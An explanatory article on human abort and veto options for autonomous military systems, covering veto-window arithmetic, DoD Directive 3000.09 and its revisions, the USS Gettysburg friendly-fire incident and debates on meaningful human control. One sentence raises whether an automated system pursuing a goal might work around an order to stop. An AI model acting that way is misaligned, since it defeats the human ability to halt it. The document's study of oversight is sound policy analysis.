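# Human abort and stand-down options in time-pressured autonomous military decisions

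## What an abort option is and how much time it leaves

An abort option is a standing way for a person to stop a military action that a machine has recommended or already begun. Armed forces have such options on air-defence guns, missile batteries and armed drones, and in the battle-management software that proposes targets to commanders. The most important features of an abort option are what the machine does if the person does nothing and how many seconds the person has to act.

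A warship's defence system might detect an object flying towards the ship. The computer classifies the object as an anti-ship missile, assigns an interceptor to it and starts a countdown on the operator's screen. When the countdown ends, the system fires unless the operator has pressed a "hold" button. The object is probably a missile, but it could be a friendly aircraft returning home with a faulty transponder. The operator has less than half a minute to tell which it is from a radar track and some radio traffic.

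Everyday speech blurs the differences between an abort, a hold and a stand-down. An *abort* permanently ends an action that someone has ordered or the machine has begun. A *hold* pauses an action but allows it to resume. A *stand-down* is a wider order that returns forces or systems from readiness to a non-attacking state. Every engagement has a *point of no return*, the moment after which no command can prevent the effect. The operator can err by failing to stop an action that should have been stopped (a *missed abort*) or by stopping one that should have gone ahead (a *false abort*).

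Either error can kill, as two incidents in the Red Sea suggest. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi anti-ship missile that had come within a nautical mile, a distance a senior defence official confirmed in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). The ship used its Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for targets that have got past the other defences. Tollast's *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (2024) put the likely speed of such missiles at around 1,100 km/h, a little over 300 metres a second, which leaves five or six seconds before impact. An operator who had wrongly stopped the gun at that point would have had almost no time to reconsider.

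The missed abort came in December of the same year, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two surface-to-air missiles at two American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed its target, whose crew had ejected, and the other narrowly missed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the timeline from the Navy's investigation. The cruiser fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. At 11:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on a track that the ships had taken for a cruise missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. An order in the first minute might have prevented the second shot, but after five minutes it could have protected only a third jet, which the cruiser had targeted but not fired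 on.

### Consent and veto

No automatic mode chose those targets. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that investigators held the cruiser's commanding officer responsible for the decision to shoot. The imaginary warship, by contrast, fires by default. It is under *veto control*, which means the system acts unless a person stops it, even if no one has responded. Under *consent control*, the system acts only if a person approves.

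Writers on autonomous weapons usually describe a human whose consent is required as "in the loop" and one who holds a veto as "on the loop." These terms fit well enough, but they describe the person's position and leave out the effect of not responding. That omission matters when time is short because, under veto control, an operator who is distracted, out of contact or still reading the screen has in effect approved.

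The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) makes nearly the same distinction. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but its design lets the operator intervene and end the engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The semi-autonomous class includes some fire-and-forget missiles, so approving a launch does not guarantee that the operator can recall the weapon afterward. The definition of an operator-supervised weapon sets no minimum time for the operator to intervene.

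The crew's control over a Phalanx gun depends on its mode. In manual mode, Phalanx identifies a threat and recommends firing, and the operator fires, so the crew has consent control. In automatic mode, the computer detects, evaluates, tracks and engages the threat, then assesses the kill (U.S. Navy, *MK 15*, 2021), which leaves the crew with at most a veto.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave human-factors research its best-known scale for such arrangements. It has ten levels, from a human who does everything to a machine that decides and acts while ignoring the human. In the version most writers now reproduce, level five is consent, in which the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. Level six is a time-limited veto, in which the person has a restricted time to object before the computer acts. At level seven, the computer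 acts and then informs the person. In practice, only the length of the restricted time separates level six from level seven, and the scale does not specify that length.

### Where a stop can act

An attack is easiest to stop before anyone has ordered it. A commander can decline the machine's recommendation, or a controller can tell one unit to leave a track alone. American forces share the radio phrase SKIP IT for the second, listed in *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), which is maintained by the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA), a joint doctrine office. At this stage, stopping the attack mainly requires someone who knows that something is wrong with the track.

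Once the order has been given, anyone who sees an error must reach the crew or the launcher by voice or data link before the weapon is released. The American term ABORT belongs to this stage, as does CONTINUE DRY, which a ground controller uses to let a pilot fly the attack pass without dropping anything.

After release, whether a crew can still abort depends on the weapon. Crews can order some missiles to destroy themselves in flight. A crew guiding a bomb by laser can steer it onto empty ground by moving the laser spot. An operator can wave off a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles until it has a target, if the drone accepts such a command and still receives it. Each of these methods needs a link that works until the last seconds, while an enemy may be trying to jam it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that control through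 continuous, high-bandwidth links is vulnerable to interference, and that direct human control may be impossible where the link cannot be continuous.

An unguided shell has no such stage. It has no receiver, so it cannot be stopped once fired. American forces use the call SPLASH to tell an observer that impact is five seconds away, but the observer cannot act on it to stop the shell. Phalanx rounds are also unguided. The gun fires up to 4,500 of them a minute, according to Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, so every second of delay in stopping a burst can put another 75 rounds in the air.

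The wording of orders to stop an attack is a hazard because similar phrases have different effects on a missile already in flight. ALSSA defines the main orders as follows.

| Order | Further firing | Missiles in flight |
|---|---|---|
| ABORT | Attack ends before weapons release | None yet |
| CHECK FIRE | Immediate pause; resuming may need coordination | Not specified |
| CEASE FIRE | Stops | Continue to intercept |
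| CEASE ENGAGEMENT | Stops against one target | Continue to intercept |
| HOLD FIRE | Stops against one target | Crews destroy them |

Despite its name, HOLD FIRE is therefore the most complete kind of abort, and CHECK FIRE is the order closest to a pause that can be resumed. CEASE FIRE is the wrong order for a controller who wants to save an aircraft when a missile is already on its way to it.

Even a correctly worded abort order works only if someone hears it and acts on it. In the same vocabulary, ROGER means only that someone has received a transmission, while WILCO means that they will comply. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, nearly every requirement for an abort failed at some point. Link 16, the network through which American ships and jets share positions, had been dropping out, and the equipment that tells friend from foe was unreliable. The first warning that something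 was seriously wrong came from a lawyer, who was not controlling a weapon. Defense-Aerospace reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or went unheard.

### The veto window

The *veto window* is the time between the moment a person learns of a pending action and the last moment at which a stop still works. For a defence against an incoming object it comes out of a subtraction:

**veto window = time to impact − last useful firing time − detection and classification time − display and command delay**

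Time to impact is the object's distance when it first comes within sensor range, divided by its closing speed. The last useful firing time is the latest point, in seconds before impact, at which firing can still help. Detection and classification time is how long the system takes to detect an object and determine what it is. The final term is the time signals take to travel from the computer to the screen and from the button to the weapon.

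The following numbers are invented. An object 30 km away closes at 600 metres a second and will arrive in 50 seconds. The defender must fire at least 15 seconds before impact, classification takes 12 seconds, and display and command take 5. That leaves 50 − 15 − 12 − 5 = 18 seconds for a person to decide whether to abort. If the same object first appears over the horizon at 12 km, it will arrive in 20 seconds. The deductions still total 32 seconds, so no time is left for that decision.

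Eighteen seconds is also the most the operator could have, and only if the system waits until the last useful moment to fire. A ship that waits that long may lose its chance of a second shot. In that time the operator has to notice and read the alert, perhaps ask somebody, decide and press the button. If two objects arrive together, the operator has nine seconds for each.

Suppose the five seconds of display and command delay in the invented figures are there only because a person is included. The machine alone then needs 27 seconds, which at this speed means first detection at 16.2 km or more. The machine with a person able to stop it needs 32 seconds, or 19.2 km. Inside 16.2 km even the machine is too late, unless it cuts its classification short. Between the two distances it can defend the ship, but no one can stop it in time. The choice between consent and veto matters most in this range,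 because under consent control the approval arrives too late and the ship goes undefended, while under veto control the system fires before anyone has had a chance to object. A veto arrangement that its designers placed at Sheridan's level six then operates at level seven, even if nothing on the operator's console has changed.

Real distances suggest that such cases are plausible. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, an unofficial reference page, the gun in automatic control ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 metres and engages at about 3,600. A missile at the speed Tollast gives would cover the distance between those ranges in 18 seconds. Those 18 seconds already allow for the last useful firing time, but not for the other two delays. If those delays were as long as in the invented example, one second would remain. At 600 metres a second, the missile would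 cover the same distance in about nine seconds, and there would be no window. Phalanx may well classify and display threats faster than in the example, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Designers can lengthen the window at either end. Longer-range sensors add time at the start, about 1.7 seconds for each extra kilometre in the invented example. A weapon that accepts commands in flight adds time at the end, because the crew can still abort after firing. If the interceptor takes ten seconds to reach its target and the crew can destroy the interceptor on the way, the window grows from 18 seconds to nearly 28. Neither change helps much against an object that first appears close by.

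### Three views of the human stop

People who accept these calculations still disagree about whether the remaining seconds allow enough human control. Some think a trained person who can stop the machine is enough, even at short notice. Others think a rushed veto is not control, because time runs out before the person can understand what they are stopping. A third group thinks commanders and designers should build in limits and stops beforehand rather than depend on a person in the moment.

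Published definitions give some support to each view. Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on earlier surveys of the term "meaningful human control", list a means of intervening among its usual elements and say the operator needs enough time to understand the incoming information. They also think direct control sacrifices the speed that armed forces want from autonomy, and they prefer that the machine act within a commander's stated intent. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, ask for a combination of measures: limits on targets, area and duration, with fail-safes; control of the environment, such as by keeping civilians out; and a user who can supervise and intervene. They count the human stop as one measure among several, so the third view can keep it.

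The views differ on facts as well as principles. They disagree about whether an operator can recognise a machine's mistake and act on it in the time available, and whether knowing that an attack can always be called off makes it easier to order one. A countdown, the first classification on the screen (anchoring) or the effort already spent (sunk costs) might bias the decision towards continuing. It is also uncertain whether an automated system that pursues a goal will stop when ordered to or learn to work around the order, and how much easier a better design could make it to use the stop.

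## The case for relying on a human veto

The case for a human veto begins with saturation attacks, in which an enemy sends more missiles or drones at once than a crew can consider one by one. If a person must approve every shot, the defence can work no faster than that person. With a veto, the system can fire without waiting for approval, and a supervisor can still stop any engagement. American policy has accepted this reasoning since 2012, though it eases approval only for supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles.

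### Why not approve every shot

Suppose the hypothetical operator who had 18 seconds to decide about one incoming object now faces six at once. If each judgement takes six seconds, the operator can make only three. Under consent control, the ship engages at most three of the objects and leaves the rest to any other defences it has. Under veto control, the ship engages every object the operator does not veto, so the operator can spend the 18 seconds on the three that look least like missiles.

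What separates the two arrangements is the fate of the tracks that nobody has time to judge. Let *p* be the chance that such a track is friendly or civilian, *F* the harm done by shooting it down, and *L* the harm done by letting a hostile object through. If interceptors always hit, firing by default does less expected harm than waiting when

**p × F < (1 − p) × L**

If one track in a hundred is friendly, and shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as losing whatever the weapon defends, the expected harm from waiting is 99 times that from firing. But if shooting down the wrong aircraft is 50 times as bad, as it might well be with an airliner and an uncrewed boat, firing loses its advantage once about one track in 50 is friendly or civilian. The case for relying on a veto is therefore strong for a warship under attack in waters that other aircraft avoid, and much weaker near an air corridor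 or a carrier whose own jets are returning.

Supporters also want a person present as a fail-safe, to limit the harm when another part of the system fails. Testers cannot try a weapon against everything it will meet, and a software fault can recur on one target after another until somebody intervenes. The person can reduce errors even without being better than the machine at recognising missiles. If the machine wrongly engages one track in 1,000 and the operator catches half of those errors, the rate falls to one in 2,000.

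That sum holds only if the operator has another source of information, such as a radio call or a flight schedule. An operator who sees only the machine's faulty track is likely to make the same mistake. This danger became familiar after American Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. The veto also has to catch the errors that matter, and a friendly jet that looks exactly like a missile on the screen will not be among the three tracks the operator checks.

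### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The fullest official version of this position is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012. Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the working group that drafted it, according to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The Pentagon replaced the directive with a revised version in January 2023.

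The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Human-supervised weapons could skip this review if they defended crewed platforms or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and did not select people as targets. They still needed testing, a legal review and approval through the ordinary purchasing rules.

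The 2023 version keeps the exemption and widens it. The main differences that bear on stopping a weapon are these.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| What a supervised weapon may defend without senior review | Crewed bases and platforms | Also deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels; the weapon may be networked and stand elsewhere |
| What it may engage | Targets other than people | Materiel, meaning equipment |
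| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If it cannot keep within them | End the engagement or seek operator input | The same |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not choose new targets | No separate rule |

Both additions in the first row go beyond the original argument. An uncrewed vessel has no crew to lose, so *L* is smaller, but the harm of hitting a friendly aircraft is unchanged. A networked weapon may be far from the place it protects, and the operator's stop command may then have to travel over a link that an enemy can jam. The limit to materiel does not protect pilots either, because a crewed aircraft is also materiel.

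The Department of Defense's 2023 text reflects the fail-safe argument, since the operator's power to override a supervised weapon expressly covers "a weapon system failure". The console must also make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. This is a basic protection under veto control, because an operator who thinks the weapon is waiting for approval will not hurry to stop it.

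The limits of time and area apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search a five-kilometre square for 30 minutes. If the drone cannot complete the engagement within those bounds, it must end the engagement or get new input from its operator before continuing. If the link is down, it cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement. The requirement gives some protection even when the live veto has failed, provided the commander set tight enough bounds.

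The 2012 text dealt with lost links more directly, requiring that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform be designed not to select and engage any target an authorised operator had not already selected if communications failed or degraded. The corresponding paragraph of the 2023 text has no such clause. The practical change may be small, because a drone built to pick its own targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode, and weapons with such a mode generally need senior review. But a reviewer can approve that design, and there is no longer a written default for a lost link. The 2012 clause also did not cover supervised autonomous weapons, which are the ones that keep firing when the link is lost.

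The department's principles for artificial intelligence provide a broader power to stop. The defense secretary adopted them in February 2020, and the 2023 directive applies them to weapons that use AI. The "Governable" principle requires engineers to give the department the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. Disengaging can end one attack, while deactivating takes the weapon out of use. Someone has to see the behaviour before doing either, so this power is more likely to protect a second target than the first.

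The directive also treats a weapon that never fires as a failure. In its glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, not "never engaging targets". Designers of a veto under this policy must therefore count false aborts as well as missed ones. The directive sets no acceptable rate for either.

The exemption from senior review covers weapons built for the attacks that leave the least time to respond, so senior officials do not have to check whether an operator can really intervene in the cases where intervention is hardest. A defender of the exemption could reply that a gun firing only at fast objects close to its own ship has a task narrow enough for ordinary testing to cover well. This argument is stronger for Phalanx than for a network of weapons protecting uncrewed boats.

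Outsiders can learn little about how strictly the department applies the review to everything else. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) declined to comment on the process for any particular weapon. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of such waivers in the 2026 defence act (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

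### No rule that a human must be in the loop

This directive neither requires American forces to keep a human "in the loop" nor bans autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does one or the other. While the 2012 text was still in force, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "in the loop" never appeared in department policy. It does not appear in the 2023 directive either. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). An article in Lawfare found the misunderstanding widespread both inside and outside the department.

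The directive does require that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) observes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the department has never clearly defined "appropriate". A commander may exercise that judgement when deciding whether to switch a weapon on, where to send it and how long it operates. On this reading, a force can comply without anyone approving individual shots. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 text also dropped "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon. The meaning hardly changed, because the text defines an operator as a person.

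The requirement for consent is weaker than it looks even for semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only targets an operator has selected. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends partly on how the department intends to use it. The same drone could need senior review if its users intended it to choose targets, but not if they intended to choose the targets themselves. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition, which has hindered talks at the United Nations.

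The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover a battle-management program that ranks targets for a commander, even if the commander accepts nearly everything the program recommends. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* favours treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The same rules would then govern both the recommendation and the strike, and the department would have to specify where in the chain a person must be able to stop the attack.

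### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The 2012 text, by contrast, was due for renewal or confirmation within five years and would have expired after ten. Horowitz attributed the timing of the 2023 edition to that schedule.

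The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. No report of a revised text has turned up, and the 2023 version is still the latest public one. Under the White House memorandum, agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and make sure that AI systems are "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A system whose supervisor has a veto easily fits that definition, and it might still fit if the supervisor had only two seconds to act, because the definition doesn't mention time.

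Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze the risk to American troops. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he asked how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire, including from weapons that act on a machine's targeting recommendation. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he counted the ability to terminate and geographical limits among the existing directive's safeguards. He also raised a diplomatic risk that the usual arguments about a veto leave out. American forces could lose their bases or overflight rights in a host country if an accident killed civilians or soldiers there, and an enemy who knew this might try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident.

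Some senators want to write the human stop into law so that a department could not remove it by revising its policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence act on 10 June. Liang reports that it would require supervision by human operators, a method of intervening or terminating, and a fail-safe that lets people take manual control. Controllers would receive adequate monitoring data, and the Pentagon would keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository may be the most useful provision, because a record of near misses could help show how often operators stop a weapon in time. In the same draft, the committee urges the department to make the most of autonomous weapons, so the sponsors evidently see the veto as a condition of using them widely. The House committee's bill is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, and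 in the summer of 2026 it was uncertain whether the Senate language would pass Congress.

Pressure to supervise many weapons at once is likely to grow whichever text applies. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the new command, which would bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, to be partly operational by 1 October 2027. The plan calls for large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems. If the number of operators does not grow at the same pace, they will find it harder to keep approving each shot, and commanders will have the same reason to prefer a veto as the crew of a ship under saturation attack.

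### Who may stop the system

So far the person with the veto has been an operator or a commander. But a modern weapon may also depend on a private company's AI model, and a company that can switch off the model has a kind of veto over every weapon that uses it. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system on which American forces depend "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The quoted phrase could apply to the whole list or only to material changes. If it applies to the whole list, a company may keep a means of disabling its product as long as the government agrees to its use.

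The clause followed a dispute over limits that a vendor had set in advance. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against it. The memorandum covers both advance restrictions like these, since they can prevent use, and a switch that a company might throw during a battle. Agencies are to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct at odds with the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year.

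Supporters of the operator's veto have good reason to agree with part of this. A supplier that turned off a ship's defences during an attack would be making a false abort that the crew could not reverse, probably without seeing the crew's radar picture. An enemy could also steal a remote switch. The 2023 directive already requires protection against tampering and interference by unauthorised parties, and a stop command needs that protection as much as a firing command does.

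However, a supplier may know about a fault in every ship before any crew has seen it, for example if it finds that its model mistakes a common transponder signal for a missile's. Even if the company were banned from switching off the model without approval, it could still warn the government, and officials could then order the weapons to stand down. That requires a working channel from the supplier to someone with the authority to give the order, and a government willing to believe a company with which it may be in dispute. Until the order arrives, each crew has only its own veto and no reason to suspect that the track on the screen is wrong.

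## The case that a hurried veto is not control

Critics of the hurried veto think it makes the operator responsible for an attack without giving them the power to act as a real check on the machine. The operator has a few seconds, sees only the track the machine has drawn, and must press a button to prevent an attack that will otherwise go ahead. If the missile hits a friendly jet, investigators can ask why the operator let it happen, even though the operator had no reason to doubt the track and no time to look for one.

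Fear of blame may also keep people from using the veto. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (2026) that an operator who wrongly overrides the machine will be blamed personally, while one who goes along with a bad recommendation can blame the machine. This is in tension with the first complaint, since operators who expected blame for missed aborts would have a reason to stop more attacks. Both could be true in different cases. A false abort that lets a missile through becomes obvious within seconds, but investigators may never learn of a strike on the wrong house.

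### Time, information and the default

Critics often fail to separate three complaints: the operator has too little time, the operator has too little information, and the arrangement favours attack. A longer veto window helps only with the first. An operator who sees only a mistaken radar track will know no more after a minute than after five seconds. Even an operator with enough time and good evidence may let the attack proceed, because stopping it means deliberately overriding a machine that is usually right.

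A rough formula combines the complaints under veto control. Let *t* be the chance that the operator has time to consider a mistaken engagement, *i* the chance that the available information then reveals the mistake, and *a* the chance that an operator who sees the mistake stops the attack.

**share of errors caught = t × i × a**

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the operator catches 10 per cent of the machine's errors. If the machine alone would wrongly engage ten tracks in 10,000, the operator would reduce that to nine. Giving every operator enough time would raise *t* to 1, but the share caught would rise only to 20 per cent.

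Under consent control, a lack of time causes false aborts instead of missed ones. But people can approve without thinking as easily as they can fail to object, and the critics consider such approval no better than an unused veto.

### Meaningful human control

A hurried veto seems to lack what diplomats and campaigners call *meaningful human control*. The term has no agreed definition, but most versions require a person to decide consciously, know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings, and be able to intervene in time. They also require the weapon to behave predictably. Article 36, a British campaign group, was already contrasting meaningful control with perfunctory control in 2013.

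In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that anyone can have meaningful control over a weapon that uses AI to find targets. In her account, the operator is one part of a system of sensors, software and screens, and the other parts influence what the operator notices and considers doing. She rejects the idea that a weapon is a neutral tool that does whatever its user wants. Her standard of moral responsibility comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. By that standard, a responsible person must have adequate knowledge, be able to foresee the outcome to some degree, and make a decision that is really their own.

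Schwarz notes that people handle routine events quickly and automatically, and save slower deliberation for unusual ones. She argues that fast, autonomous machines encourage automatic reasoning, in which people play down doubt and ignore missing evidence. She allows that training and long experience might correct this. But engineers keep updating the software, so operators may never form a reliable understanding of how it behaves.

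The operator also cannot easily tell what the machine has reacted to. Schwarz gives the example of a neural network trained to tell wolves from dogs. It sorted the pictures by their backgrounds, because the wolves tended to stand on snow and the dogs on grass. A targeting system could make a similar mistake, and its operator would see only the label. An operator who gets a questionable order from a commander at least knows something about that commander's training and prejudices.

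Speed makes both problems worse. Schwarz cites Phalanx, which completes its task within seconds. She also cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that people may not know until too late when to turn off a machine that is faster than they are. She adds that a system that predicts and recommends also creates urgency by prompting the operator to act.

These difficulties vary from weapon to weapon. The crew of a gun that fired at anything fast and close enough would have little time, but they could understand its rule. With a trained network, an operator might have ten minutes and still not understand why it selected a target. Schwarz's standard is also demanding. She objects that no one can *ensure* the conditions for moral agency with these weapons, but armies cannot ensure them among tired and frightened soldiers either. She still finds the legal concept useful for protecting a minimum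 of human involvement.

### When the machine only recommends

Amoroso and colleagues argue that many of these objections often apply even to consent control. They extend the demand for meaningful control to decision-support systems, which recommend targets or warn of attacks but leave the decision to people. They distinguish *inherent* scarcity of time, which the threat itself causes, from *induced* scarcity, which arises when an organisation expects its staff to keep up with the software.

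Their example of inherently scarce time is nuclear early warning. A missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, and supporters of AI hope that faster detection will give leaders more time to decide. But even a very accurate system can raise a false alarm, and acting on one could be so catastrophic that people must check every warning. If the software reports a launch two minutes sooner but its opaque reasoning adds three minutes to the check, leaders have one minute less to decide. This argument assumes that the AI's warning takes longer to check. If officers would have spent just as long verifying a warning from older equipment, leaders gain the full two minutes.

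One example of induced scarcity is the Israeli army's alleged use of AI to recommend bombing targets in Gaza. The paper relies on investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call, which quoted anonymous sources. The sources said that automation raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged reviewers by how many targets they produced. At 100 targets a day, one officer working eight hours could spend nearly five minutes on each, and five officers could spend 24 minutes. If the reports are right, the army largely chose the pace itself.

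One source described spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, to make sure that the target was male. The same reporting put the system's error rate at about 10 per cent, and the errors included people with little or no connection to a militant group. Checking a target's sex could not reveal that kind of error, so the reviewers needed different evidence as well as more time.

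Amoroso and colleagues call such a review a "procedural façade of control". Technically, the default was not to attack, since an officer had to approve each strike. But officers have a reason to approve strikes if their superiors reward approvals. A force that switched from veto to consent control could therefore remain biased towards attack if it kept the same performance targets.

### A minimum of five seconds

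If the window for a veto is too short, a legislature could set a minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, has proposed that at least five seconds pass between a machine's lethal recommendation and the resulting engagement. In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik imagines a naval officer whose console shows an attack craft with a 94 per cent confidence score. The officer can read the score before approving the strike, but has no time to ask what accounts for the other 6 per cent.

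Viteznik bases the number partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, people cannot form even a minimal understanding of the situation. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which more time adds little. She bases the upper limit on research on combat identification, which found that identification became significantly worse when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds.

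Neither kind of evidence fits the case closely. An operator may need longer than a driver, because the driver looks up at a real road while the operator looks at a display that may be wrong. The combat research concerns information that arrives late, whereas fresh information can keep arriving during a deliberate pause. Five seconds is a reasonable guess, but these studies do not show that judgement becomes reliable at that point.

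The floor would apply by default to lethal decisions about people or platforms, such as ships and aircraft, when the engagement is not time-critical. Commanders could waive it for operational need, or require more time where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous. Viteznik excludes systems that intercept incoming munitions, such as those that protect vehicles from rockets or shoot down mortar rounds.

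Without these exclusions, the floor would fail in close defence. When the Houthi missile came within a nautical mile of USS Gravely, a five-second pause would have used up nearly all the time left. But an exclusion for munitions works only if the object is a munition. If a machine misidentified a friendly jet as a cruise missile, as the ships did on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the exclusion would remove a badly needed pause.

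Viteznik also considers the British Tornado that an American Patriot battery shot down in 2003. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. Viteznik concedes that a five-second minimum might not have prevented the error, but thinks it could make a solution possible. But on a crowded screen, five seconds may leave the operator less than a second for each target.

Another objection is that Chinese or Russian weapons without a five-second floor could fire first. Viteznik replies that American forces already operate with network delays, and that even Aegis and Patriot, two fast air-defence systems, give supervisors a few seconds. But she puts those windows in the low single digits, so some may be shorter than five seconds. In that case, the floor would slow those systems wherever no exclusion or waiver applied.

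### Judgement, control and effects

Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum time for the human judgement it requires. Human Rights Watch objects that the directive also does not say who decides what level of judgement is appropriate. The group criticises the Pentagon for deleting the word "control" from several passages in 2023. It prefers "control" because the word covers both a mental judgement and the physical act that carries it out. An operator who recognises a friendly jet just after the last chance to abort lacks control in this sense, because the correct judgement can no longer be carried out.

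A Pentagon official told campaigners that the department had removed the word "control" for technical accuracy, after questions about how control differed from judgement. Human Rights Watch's example is weaker than its general point, because the deleted phrase concerned loss of control to unauthorised parties, such as an enemy who hijacks a weapon, rather than an operator's ability to stop it.

A change to the definition of an "unintended engagement" may matter more. The 2012 wording covered force that damaged people or objects operators had not meant to target, while the 2023 wording covers force *against* them. Human Rights Watch fears that the new wording excludes civilian harm from a strike on the intended target, even though such harm is a good reason to call off an attack. The official said the department had meant to broaden the term.

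Human Rights Watch accepts that the directive's exemption for local defence may be legitimate. More broadly, it wants a treaty that would ban both weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control and autonomous weapons that target people, and would require meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, also wants a treaty but does not insist on a live veto. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), records its representative saying that the law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The ICRC's 2021 position, as Amoroso and colleagues restate it, combines limits on duration, scope and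 scale with provision for timely intervention or deactivation.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposes two rules that would reduce what an operator has to notice. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because of the risk to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A soldier can surrender after the machine has selected him, and an operator with a few seconds may not see it. The second would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A civilian bus that has carried troops may be back in civilian use by the time of the strike, but a tank is very unlikely to change status.

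### What states agreed in Geneva

Governments have debated these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal.

The expert group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included a measure under which states should ensure that people could deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", "and/or" that the weapon could destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The draft did not define "timely", and a weapon with a self-destruct timer and no stop button would have satisfied its wording. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, urged states to keep in the text the ability to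 deactivate or neutralise a weapon.

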